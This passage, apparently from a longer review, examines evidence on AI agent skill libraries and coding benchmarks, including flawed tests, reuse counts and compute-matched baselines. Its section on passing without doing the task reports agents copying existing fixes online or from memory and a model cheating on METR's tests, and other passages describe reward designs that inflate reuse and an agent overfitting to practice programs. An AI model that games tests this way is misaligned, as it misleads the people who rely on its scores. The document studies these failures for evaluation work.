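In nanobot, MiniMax-M2.7 improved from 90.97 to 94.50 after a first run, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.77 to 0.99. DeepSeek created no skills in that condition, so its collapse can't be the result of skills that fitted the first run too closely. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also created no skills in the other two PostSkill collapses, both in OpenClaw. Peng and colleagues attribute most declines to the quality and fit of the skills, but that can't explain these three. A failure somewhere in the workflow seems more likely.

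DeepSeek's fall to 4.80 in PreSkill is also hard to attribute to bad skills. The model created 27 skills for 101 tasks, so at least 74 tasks had none. An overall average of 4.80 means those 74 tasks averaged at most about 7%, compared with the model's baseline score of 77.77.

In the seven rows without a PostSkill collapse, the change from the baseline ranged from −2.12 to +3.53 points. Each task ran only once per condition, so differences of that size could be chance. In a small check on four tasks, skills written in advance raised the score by 4.05 points, but an empty skill file raised it by 19.84, which is another reason for caution. For MiniMax-M2.7, the whole PostSkill workflow also used almost four times as many tokens as the baseline.

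Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, report more consistent gains from a commercial service that compiles skills from agents' runs. All six authors work at Zep AI, which offers the service. In their main experiments, a strong model (Claude Opus 5.5) attempts each task, and the service turns attempts that passed the benchmark's checks into written skills. The researchers freeze the skills, then have three cheaper models do the same tasks with and without them. The skills raised the success rate by 4.5 to 18.8 points in all 26 combinations of benchmark, model and reasoning effort they tested.

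Chalef and colleagues say that these experiments don't test transfer to new tasks. Most of the benefit came on tasks the strong model had already solved. On a benchmark of bank customer service, the skills added 17.0 points on the 40 tasks the strong model had solved in all four attempts, but only 0.6 points on the 30 tasks it had never solved.

AppWorld gives a closer comparison, because each of its scenarios has three variants with different details. Success rates rose by 5.9 to 22.2 points on the 96 tasks where the strong model's run on the same task had contributed to a skill. On 48 other tasks from the same scenarios, they changed by −1.4 to +2.1 points, except that one model at low effort gained 9.0. If the skills contained general procedures for each scenario, we might expect them to help more with its other variants. However, the cheaper models already completed 69% to 93% of all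 the AppWorld tasks without skills, so they had limited room to improve.

There are some signs that the skills transfer. On a third benchmark, scores still rose by 2.0 to 5.6 points on tasks that the strong model had failed, although the longer prompt and extra tool that came with the skills might also explain this. The one direct test used household tasks in simulated rooms that were not used to make the skills. The success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% with one kind of example in the prompt, and from 74.6% to 82.8% with a more relevant example.

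To measure how far to trust each skill, the service also keeps a running 95% lower bound on its success rate, based on later uses whose outcomes a tool, person or outside system has verified. For n successes without a failure, the bound is n ÷ (n + 3.84), so 20 out of 20 gives 84%, close to the 86% from the zero-failure formula. These later uses are better evidence than a replay of the original task because each version of the skill is fixed before anyone uses it, but they still need to represent the range of uses the skill is meant to cover.

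### Tests that accept wrong programs

The zero-failure bound also assumes that a program that passes a test got that case right, but many tests check only part of the result. Researchers in automated program repair met this problem before language models could write much code. Their tools searched for a change that would make a failing test suite pass, and some of these changes were wrong in ways the suite didn't check. The field came to distinguish a plausible patch, which passes the tests, from a correct one. In 2023, the EvalPlus project found the same weakness in popular sets of short programming problems. It generated many additional tests, and some model-written programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

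Tests for larger software projects have this weakness too. In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model receives the code of an open-source Python project and a problem that a user reported, and its fix must pass tests that the project's developers wrote. *UTBoost* (2025) generated more tests and ran them on fixes that had already passed. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, 170 of the 599 fixes it rechecked were wrong (28.4%). On SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that engineers had screened for quality, 92 of 584 were wrong (15.7%).

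*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The developers had changed how the function escape() writes special characters. Another function, urlize(), which turns web addresses in text into links, needed a matching change. The developers' tests checked only the output of escape(), so a fix that left urlize() unchanged passed them all.

A fix can also introduce errors by changing behaviour beyond what the issue required. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that such errors accounted for 36.4% of the clearly incorrect fixes it identified.

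*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes between tests that never run the relevant code and tests that run it but don't check the result closely enough. It finds the second kind with a version of mutation testing, creating plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests and then writing new tests that reject them.

More rounds of repair don't help when the tests miss the fault. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) split its tests into visible and hidden ones. Depending on the setting, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. In one setting, all 55 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's programs passed the visible tests, so it had nothing to revise, but five failed the hidden tests.

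### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit didn't estimate how many of the other 362 problems are flawed.

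Both main defects cause correct solutions to fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For instance, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that names the function something else fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

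These defects make agents look less capable than they are. OpenAI's result is compatible with UTBoost's finding that some passing fixes are wrong, because OpenAI looked at problems that its model often failed. Those problems are more likely to reveal tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept wrong ones.

The audit also found that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. This raises scores, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply an arbitrary function name that a competent programmer could not guess. Its pass may then reflect memorization, even if it can also solve the problem.

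OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. Investigators using AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

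The SWE-Bench Pro review sorted the defects into four main types. Three can make a reasonable solution fail: overly strict tests, prompts that omit something the tests require, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. Only the fourth, tests that check too little of the requested feature, lets an incomplete fix pass. The investigators gave this label to 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4%.

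OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, also found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also produce a correct program without working out how to write it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

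In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) gave three open models 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and recorded everything the agents did. The same three models then judged by majority vote whether the agent had tried to obtain an existing solution, for example by finding it online or writing it out from memory. With internet access, agents tried this in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs, depending on the model. The model that did it most passed the tests with the help of such a shortcut in 72.1% of all its runs.

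The standard prompt didn't forbid looking up a solution, and a human programmer might do the same. When Ludwig and colleagues told the agents to work independently, attempts to look up a solution fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%. With internet access, the pass rate of the model that took the most shortcuts dropped from 89.6% to 76.9%. It still solved most of the tasks, so an agent that uses a shortcut may be able to solve the task without it, but the run isn't evidence that it can.

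On DeepSWE, a second benchmark with 113 tasks, agents also looked for existing solutions in more than half of runs under the standard prompt. But at most 7.7% of runs passed with the help of one, so the effect on scores depends heavily on whether a solution is available. All these rates are based on language models' judgements. In the runs that people also checked, the models agreed with human reviewers on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes.

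How evaluators score runs in which a model cheats can greatly change the result. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. This method gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, while counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.

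Leaving them out removed the data for several of the longest tasks. According to R&D World, the estimate was then 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The model's behavior was the same in all three calculations, and the highest estimate is over twenty times the lowest only because the calculations differ in what counts as passing.

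### What hidden tests can support

Good testing can avoid most of these problems. The agent can't tune its program to hidden tests. Tests written by someone other than the agent are less likely to repeat its misunderstanding of the task, and a large enough set will reveal even a fairly low error rate. If a frozen program passes 300 hidden cases drawn at random from the same source as the fixtures, that is good evidence at level 3, provided that the tests check the result properly and the agent couldn't look up the answers.

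Hidden tests expose programs that only suit the practice cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives agents practice cases to work with, then scores them on hidden ones. In one task, an agent had to make MicroPython, a compact version of Python, run faster. It built shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs and left the core of the interpreter unchanged. It also measured its progress only on those programs, so its tests couldn't show whether other programs ran faster.

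A lower score on hidden tests doesn't prove that an agent learned such a shortcut, because the hidden cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* therefore compared the agents' drop in score on a building-design task with the drop for the best-known designs. The agents' drop was larger by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this difference was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

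*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests pairing each public benchmark task with an unpublished one of similar difficulty. A model that does much better on the public tasks may have seen them before. But close matches are hard to make. In one comparison of 20 models, scores still differed by up to 16 points between tasks that had passed formal checks for similarity.

Hiding only the tests for the current task may not be enough. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents extended a program through a series of requests. Leaving the tests for earlier requests in the code raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. Those tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features, but they also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on.

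The source of the tests matters too. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) collected 1,964 attempts by language models at recent programming-contest problems. Of these, 596 passed all the public sample tests, so those tests can't reveal any faults that remain in them. Test suites that a coding agent wrote to find such faults did better than every other method compared, including one in the style of EvalPlus.

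Hidden tests stop being independent once developers act on the results. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that builds agents with 40% to 70% of the tests visible and keeps the rest hidden for reporting. The hidden tests include reworded requests and boundary cases, such as an order exactly at the refund threshold. In production, any hidden test that the agent fails becomes visible, and the system rebuilds the agent. This should improve the product, but estimating its new error rate then requires fresh tests.

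Even 300 perfect results are evidence only about the source the cases came from, so script S could still pass. Random draws can also miss rare cases within the claimed range. If one invoice in 200 is in dollars, there is a 22% chance that 300 random invoices include none. Script C would misjudge only some dollar invoices, so it could pass even if the sample included a few. To find such faults, a tester has to choose cases deliberately or hold out whole families of tasks.

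## Reuse of code the agent wrote

Papers on skill libraries often count how many times an agent calls its stored code again. A high count does not by itself show that the code is general, even though a function that suits only one task should be of little use in others. An agent can reuse a shortcut as easily as a general procedure, and papers use "reuse" for several different events.

### Five things that papers call reuse

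Suppose the agent in the accounts department has written a function that converts currencies. A paper might describe any of these events as reuse:

1. The agent stores the function in its library.
2. The harness retrieves the function for a new task and adds it to the prompt, where the model may ignore it.
3. The agent uses the function in one task, perhaps the one it was working on when it wrote the function.
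4. The agent calls or copies the function in a different task from the first one that used it. This is direct reuse.
5. The agent does so, and the result is better or cheaper than it would have been without the function.

A count of calls may not distinguish repeated use within one task from reuse across tasks. An agent that converts ten lines of one invoice makes ten calls, but it has used the function in only one task. To establish that reuse improved the result, a researcher also has to compare the agent with one that lacks the function.

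Direct reuse doesn't show that the code is right either. Suppose the department stores script S, which looks only at the supplier's name, under the description "checks invoices". If 1,000 invoices arrive next month, the agent will run S on all of them, and the paper could report 1,000 uses of a single stored skill even if S was wrong on many. Script P, which applies the real rule, would have the same count. The count depends on how often the agent picks the script, and the agent may pick it by its description without looking at the code.

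### How three systems build their libraries

Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, examined three systems whose designers had reported gains over simpler methods.

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system of the same name that turns written mathematical proofs into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. Its two components, the prover and the evolver, share a library of lemmas, which are small results that help to prove larger ones. The prover breaks a written proof into steps and requests lemmas that might help. It then retrieves lemmas from the library, writes a formal proof and submits it to Isabelle. Meanwhile, the evolver proves the requested lemmas and tries to make existing ones more general, for instance by replacing a specific number with a variable.

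TroVE writes Python programs that solve maths problems and answer questions about tables. It generates 15 candidate programs for each problem: five without its function library, five with it, and five that each create a new function. It then selects the most common answer. TroVE adds functions from successful candidates to the library and periodically removes those it rarely uses.

AgentOptimizer builds its library before the test. A model works on 20 training problems and adds, revises or deletes Python functions to improve its results. The agent can then call these functions as tools on 80 other problems.

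The original papers reported that LEGO-Prover raised the share of problems solved from 39.3% to 50% on miniF2F, a set of competition maths problems. TroVE raised it from 36% to 47% on TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, and AgentOptimizer raised it from 53.8% to 62.5% on precalculus problems from the MATH dataset.

### Lemmas that LEGO-Prover used only once

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for reuse only in successful attempts, because reuse in a failed attempt can't explain a higher score. They counted a lemma as used verbatim if the proof contained its whole text, and as used by name if the proof contained its name. They counted a lemma that appeared in two proofs as reused once.

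With GPT-4o-mini, the prompts of successful attempts contained 583 lemmas. The resulting proofs used 47 of them by name and 13 verbatim, but reused one by name and none verbatim. Across the five models in the study, the proofs used 346 of 1,583 lemmas by name, but reused only four by name and one verbatim.

LEGO-Prover reused one lemma verbatim, a useful general rule about exponents, that a^(mn) = (a^m)^n. The only lemma reused by name more than once defines f(x) as 5x + 4 and then proves that 5x + 4 equals f(x). Ranking lemmas by reuse would therefore put a useless one at the top. Some of the matches could also be coincidences, because its name, "f_x", is generic.

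A model might still benefit from a lemma by copying it with changes. To detect this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues defined a score for soft use:

soft_use(L, P) = |LCS(L, P)| ÷ |L|

L is the lemma and P is the proof, both split into tokens at spaces. LCS is their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If a lemma has 50 tokens and 40 of them appear in the proof in the same order, the score is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. Extra text in the proof doesn't lower the score, because a proof normally contains more than one lemma.

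One of the paper's examples is a proof that (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)…(2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴) = 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸. A lemma that gives the general formula for such products scored 0.96, because the model had copied it with a new name and slightly different brackets. An irrelevant lemma scored 0.378. A third lemma, k¹² = (k⁶)², scored about 0.7 even though the proof used none of its methods. A fairly high score can therefore come from phrases that many formal proofs share.

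The researchers varied the score needed to count as soft use. At a threshold of about 0.7, almost no solved problem shared a soft-used lemma with another problem. As they raised the threshold, this sharing fell to zero while 30% to 40% of solved problems still showed soft use. They also used embeddings to look for lemmas that resembled two proofs in meaning. A lemma typically resembled one proof closely and the next most similar proof much less. Neither test would reliably detect an idea that the model borrowed and expressed very differently, but such a rewrite would also lose the benefit of Isabelle's check.

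A lemma can be correct and general and still go unreused. Isabelle had verified the product formula for products of any length, but apparently no other solved problem needed it. Frequent reuse doesn't show generality either, since a shortcut like script S can be reused constantly. The counts may be low partly because the benchmark's problems have few lemmas in common. Retrieval also limited reuse, because for some problems the harness retrieved no lemma that it had also retrieved for another problem. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest building a test set from a known library, which would show how much reuse was possible.

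### What TroVE and AgentOptimizer reused

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), found no direct reuse in either LEGO-Prover or TroVE. The 2026 study used more datasets and found that TroVE does reuse functions, sometimes thousands of times. Most of the reused functions are trivial, such as adding up a column or finding a median. One function, is_cube, is supposed to recognise cubes but tests whether a number equals its own cube, which is true only of −1, 0 and 1. It still appears once in the count of functions reused in correct solutions.

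AgentOptimizer also reused functions on problems it hadn't used to build the library. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 154 of 240 attempts at geometry problems, and those solutions include 44 recorded uses of library functions. Some of the functions do real geometry, such as computing the volume and surface area of a cone. But the most used ones have names like "solve_math_problem_fixed" and mostly pass an expression to an existing algebra package, which is the main reason they work on new problems. The agent without a library could also run Python, so it could call the package itself in a line or two.

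### Giving the simpler method the same budget

Another weakness of the original comparisons is that the library systems used more compute than the methods they beat. A compute-matched baseline is a simpler method given the same budget of tokens or money as the method under test. Without one, a library can seem to help when the extra attempts raised the score. Suppose a prover has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With six attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, even if it learns nothing between attempts.

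LEGO-Prover's evaluation gave it and its baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used 6 to 14 times as much compute, partly because its evolver ran in the background. TroVE generated 15 programs per problem and its baseline only five. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that Voyager's evaluation also matched systems by rounds rather than compute.

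They matched the budgets approximately, using API prices for commercial models and total tokens for open ones. The table shows the percentage of miniF2F problems solved when they cut LEGO-Prover's budget to equal the baseline's.

| Model | Share of test set used | LEGO-Prover, original budget | LEGO-Prover, matched budget | Draft-Sketch-Prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 29.3 | 23.8 | 23.1 |
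| o3-mini | 10% | 27.8 | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 30.6 | 15.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 25.8 | 17.5 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 29.0 | 15.7 | 8.2 |

LEGO-Prover led with four of the five models on its original budget, but it clearly led with only one after the budgets were matched. The o3-mini and Qwen3 results cover about 24 problems, so a gap of four or five percentage points is roughly one problem. The GPT-4o-mini and Llama results cover all 244 problems, and LEGO-Prover led with one of these models and trailed with the other.

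Cutting LEGO-Prover's budget could be unfair if a library needs time to grow, so the researchers also ran a comparison that gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts. Draft-Sketch-Prove then usually matched or beat LEGO-Prover, although the researchers couldn't afford a fully matched run with o3-mini. With Llama, LEGO-Prover stayed ahead, but its lead shrank by more than half. To test whether reuse explained the remaining lead, they stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing lemmas between problems. It solved 30.9% of the problems without sharing and 29.0% with it, so reuse across problems doesn't explain the lead. They speculate that Llama is better at revising code than at writing it in one go.

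TroVE was compared with a matched baseline that wrote 15 programs without a library. With Llama 3.1, the baseline scored higher on nine of ten problem sets. With the older CodeLlama, TroVE scored higher on four, including precalculus, where it scored 20.4% and the baseline 15.4%. But none of TroVE's correct precalculus solutions with CodeLlama reused a stored function. On TabMWP, TroVE reused functions thousands of times but scored below the baseline with both models. TroVE's gains and its reuse of functions were therefore largely on different problem sets.

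AgentOptimizer cost more than an agent with no library and didn't solve more problems, so the comparison didn't need a matched baseline. On geometry with GPT-4o, AgentOptimizer scored 64.2% at a cost of $11.22, while the agent with no library scored 66.3% at $1.28. The scores differ by less than two problems out of 80, though AgentOptimizer cost almost nine times as much.

The study covers models that are now old or small, from CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o and o3-mini. More capable models may write better functions and recognise more opportunities to use them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues argue that higher scores against a baseline that uses less compute are poor evidence that library learning works, but they don't claim that it can't work.

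### Tasks designed for reuse

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that give them a reason to reuse code. The benchmark has 126 tasks in 21 families. In a typical task, the agent makes the same series of API calls for several items, such as three cat breeds. Harder versions have more items and more calls per item. In "Skill Mode", the agent can save a series of calls as a program and run it on other items.

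All eight models solved at least as many tasks in Skill Mode as without it. GPT-5.2 went from 109 tasks to 114, and its average token use fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million. The token figures include only tasks that the model solved both with and without Skill Mode, so they leave out any tokens it wasted on skills that led to failure.

On average, the models ran each saved skill between 3.2 and 4.8 times. But an agent can run a skill that many times within a single task, by running it on each breed of cat, and the definition used here counts that as one use. The prompt also tells agents about the skill tools, and Chen and colleagues observed that weaker models saved and ran skills even when they didn't need to.

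Much of the token savings doesn't require reuse across tasks. A program can pass the result of one call straight to the next, so the model doesn't have to read and repeat it. In a separate test on 48 tasks, agents wrote throwaway scripts with the values for the current task built in. GPT-5.2 used 60,000 tokens with these scripts, 260,000 with skills and 1.18 million with neither. It solved 85% of the tasks with scripts, 90% with skills and 94% with neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also used fewer tokens with scripts than with skills, and it solved more tasks (96% against 90%).

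Chen and colleagues also let skills call other skills, which should help if agents are building a library of general parts. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% with simple skills to 79% with nested ones, and its token use more than doubled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96% of the tasks but used over 50% more tokens. In one failure, a skill that looked up dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed. The skill that called it needed text there and crashed, and so did the skill that called that one. A fault that a simple skill might survive can therefore spread to the skills that depend on it.

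The best evidence of reuse on new tasks comes from an experiment that moved skills between difficulty levels. The agent first solved tasks at one level, then used its saved skills, without changing them, on tasks at another level in the same family. With skills from easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 of 21 hard tasks instead of 16, and Claude solved 21 instead of 20. With skills from hard tasks, Gemini solved 60 of 63 easy tasks instead of 55, and Claude solved 60 either way. However, the new tasks involved the same APIs and the same kind of item, and the gains in accuracy were small.

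A third version applied skills from hard tasks to hard tasks. The paper is inconsistent about whether these were the same tasks, but each family has only one hard task, so they must have been the same if the skills stayed within their family. Claude's token use fell by 76% in this version but by only 19% when its skills came from easy tasks. Gemini's fell by 42% and 41%, so the advantage of having seen the same task varied greatly between models.

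### Rewarding an agent for reuse

SAGE goes further and trains a model to reuse its own skills. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, trained it on AppWorld, whose scenarios each contain three similar tasks. During training, the agent does two tasks from one scenario in a row and can use skills from the first in the second. The rewards are:

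R₁ = r₁ + [r₁ = 1] × [r₂ = 1] × u

R₂ = r₂ + [r₂ = 1] × u

Here r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary scores for the two tasks, from 0 to 1. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it isn't, and u is 1 if the agent used a skill from the first task in the second. If the agent completes both tasks and reuses a skill, it earns 2 points for each task instead of 1.

The bonus depends on using a skill and succeeding, but the skill doesn't have to contribute to the success. An agent that could finish the second task unaided can double its reward by calling an old function along the way. Because training directly rewarded reuse, how often a trained agent reuses skills is weak evidence that the skills are useful. When Wang and colleagues compared reward schemes, the bonus made the agent use skills more often, but runs that used a skill succeeded about as often with the bonus as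 without it.

The scores on test tasks are better evidence because they don't include the bonus. The agent trained with the bonus completed 72.0% of the tasks, compared with 69.8% for the agent trained on ordinary scores alone. It completed all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios, compared with 55.4% for the other agent.

Emptying the trained agent's library barely changed the share of tasks it completed (71.4%), but the share of fully completed scenarios fell to 54.8%, or about three fewer of the 56. A shared skill may make the three tasks in a scenario succeed or fail together, which would raise the share of fully completed scenarios without changing the share of completed tasks. The agent also wrote fewer tokens with its library, 1,475 per task compared with 1,937.

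The new tasks closely resembled the ones that had produced the skills. Some tasks in a scenario have identical instructions and differ only in the simulated user. In the main evaluation, the harness also received information about which tasks belonged to the same scenario. When it had to find skills by comparing them with the request, task completion fell to 66.3%. Matching the wording of requests restored it to 72.0%, mostly by finding tasks from the same scenario again. The results therefore support a level 3 claim, that skills work on new cases from the same source. Wang and colleagues say that adapting skills across scenarios is difficult.

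SAGE's token saving also depends on the baseline. The paper reports that SAGE used 59% fewer tokens than a model trained without a library, but only SAGE started from a model that had already learned from successful runs by Claude. A model trained without a library from that same start used 1,284 tokens per task, fewer than SAGE's 1,475, but its task completion rate of 66.1% was lower than SAGE's.

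### When reuse pays for itself

A library can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A company that processes the same kind of invoice every day has good reason to write a script once instead of paying a model to work out the steps each time. If the library costs B to build, and a task costs c₀ without it and c₁ with it, the company saves money after n tasks if

n × (c₀ − c₁) > B

A script that costs $5 to write and saves 2 cents per invoice pays for itself after 250 invoices. SkillCraft's savings are promising in this respect because its main token counts include the tokens used to write the skills.

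Reusing code saves money only if each use costs less than solving the problem without it. AgentOptimizer's geometry library cost $9.70 to build with GPT-4o, and the 80 test problems cost $1.52 with the library and $1.28 without it. More problems would have increased the loss, because the model had to read the descriptions of its tools every time. Badly written skills can also increase token use. When Chen and colleagues gave several models skills that MiniMax-M2.1 had written, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase.

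A lower cost also doesn't show that the stored code is correct. Script S needs only the supplier's name, so it is even cheaper to run than script P, and it would recover its cost just as quickly while rejecting good invoices. A cost comparison therefore needs an accuracy check on the same tasks, including those the agent fails.

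## Whether the stored skill causes the improvement

An agent that stores skills usually has other advantages too. It may make more attempts, keep more of its history in the prompt, receive a grader's feedback on which attempts succeeded, or get advice from a stronger model. Any of these could raise its score even if the skills were useless. To isolate the skills' contribution, an experimenter has to vary the skills and hold these other factors fixed.

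Suppose the agent in the accounts department judges more invoices correctly after it stores a page of notes. Each comparison below tests a different explanation for the improvement.

| What the comparison agent gets instead of the notes | What a difference in scores would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Adding the notes changes the score, for whatever reason |
| Raw records of the runs behind the notes | Turning experience into notes matters, beyond the experience itself |
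| Text of equal length on another subject, or notes with an altered rule | The content matters, beyond the presence of more text |
| Notes that it wrote before trying any invoice | Experience matters, beyond what the model already knew |
| Notes that another model wrote | The writer's ability matters |

Both agents also need the same budget, as in the compute-matched tests of LEGO-Prover and TroVE.

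### Adding a skill and taking it away

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including office work, finance and natural science. People wrote or selected the skills for each task, and a program checked the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

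Because the agents did the same tasks in identical environments, the comparison is strong evidence that the skill files caused the gain. But reviewers rejected candidate tasks if the results with and without skills didn't measurably differ, so the average gain on tasks in general is probably smaller.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of a skill helped. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained expected outputs or numbers specific to one task. Yet in one of the ten tasks with the largest gains, the useful content included the exact file format that the checking program inspects. In another, a skill with a ready-made script and calibrated settings raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. The researchers also acknowledge that skills lengthen the prompt and that their study lacks a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

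A skill can only help if the agent loads it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment on 84 SkillsBench tasks with three conditions. Agents were told to load the right skills in the first, decided for themselves whether to load them in the second, and also had to pick them out from distractors in the third. Performance dropped substantially across the three conditions, even though the right skills were available in all of them. If a skill makes no difference in a test, the agent may not have used it.

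### Skills that agents write before trying the task

Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself, using three of their 18 combinations. In the first session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. In the second, a fresh copy of the agent attempted the task with those skills. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Harness and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Human-curated skills |
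|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, which is evidence against the idea that any procedural text helps. But the experiment doesn't test learning from experience, because the agents wrote the skills before attempting the task, and there was no matching condition in which they wrote them afterward.

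Poor advice was only part of the problem. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers audited, the agent never opened its skills. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing skills sometimes used up the time for the task itself. Some skills did contain confident errors. For a task about a 3D scan, the agent's skill wrongly stated that the coordinates were in millimetres, and the second session ran the accompanying script without question. (The researchers later changed the checker to accept that reading as well.)

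The clearest success was a skill for repairing a web page. It worked because it contained the answers for that specific page, listing the faulty components and the labels that the checker looks for.

The size of the deficit also varies between versions of the benchmark. The *SoK* survey by Jiang and colleagues cites an earlier result on 86 tasks, where self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current set shares 79 tasks with an earlier 86-task version, and some of those tasks have changed, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

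### The same experience without a skill library

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill library adds anything beyond a record of past work. It used sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work), ordered roughly from easy to hard so that skills from early tasks might help with later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback from the grader and could write or revise skills.

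Agents that worked through a sequence of tasks usually did better than agents that started afresh on each one. Average reward rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of three models and five fields. But these agents kept their history and feedback as well as their skills. The researchers therefore also tested agents that kept their history and feedback but couldn't write skills, using two of the models and three of the fields. These agents relied on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its prompt without any change to its weights.

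The average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.469 for fresh starts, 0.585 for history and feedback alone, and 0.582 with a skill library as well. The total gain of 0.113 therefore splits into

(0.585 − 0.469) + (0.582 − 0.585) = 0.116 − 0.003

On average, history and feedback account for all of the gain. However, the agents with a library also had the history, so the test can't show how useful a library would be once the history no longer fits in the prompt, which is one of the main reasons to build one.

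Averages could also hide differences between kinds of task. On tasks with one exact answer, the library did better than in-context learning in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. In-context learning did better in five of six comparisons on open-ended tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help with fixed procedures and strict output requirements but can tie the agent too closely to old solutions when a task is open-ended. Some of these differences are tiny. For example, the exact-answer scores in finance, 0.364 and 0.455, match 4 and 5 correct out of 11, which would be a difference of one task.

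In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of giving an agent the same experience. For each task, they made both aids from the same five recorded runs. One was a "workflow memory", a cleaned-up record of what the agent had done. The other was a skill, which condensed the record into instructions, checks and warnings.

In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 59.1% of the time with no experience, 55.9% with workflows and 61.9% with skills. The advantage of skills over workflows was 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4). Both came from the same runs, so the form of the experience seems to matter. Length may be part of the reason, since agents ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with workflows and 4.4% with skills. The advantage of skills over no experience was only 2.8 points, which could easily be chance.

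Those totals combine skills from successful runs with skills from failed ones. The researchers tested two agents on three benchmarks, and simple averages over the six combinations show how much the source matters:

| Source of the experience | Success with workflows | Success with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Five successful runs | 56.8% | 73.8% |
| Three successful, two failed | 60.2% | 68.3% |
| Five failed runs | 46.2% | 45.7% |

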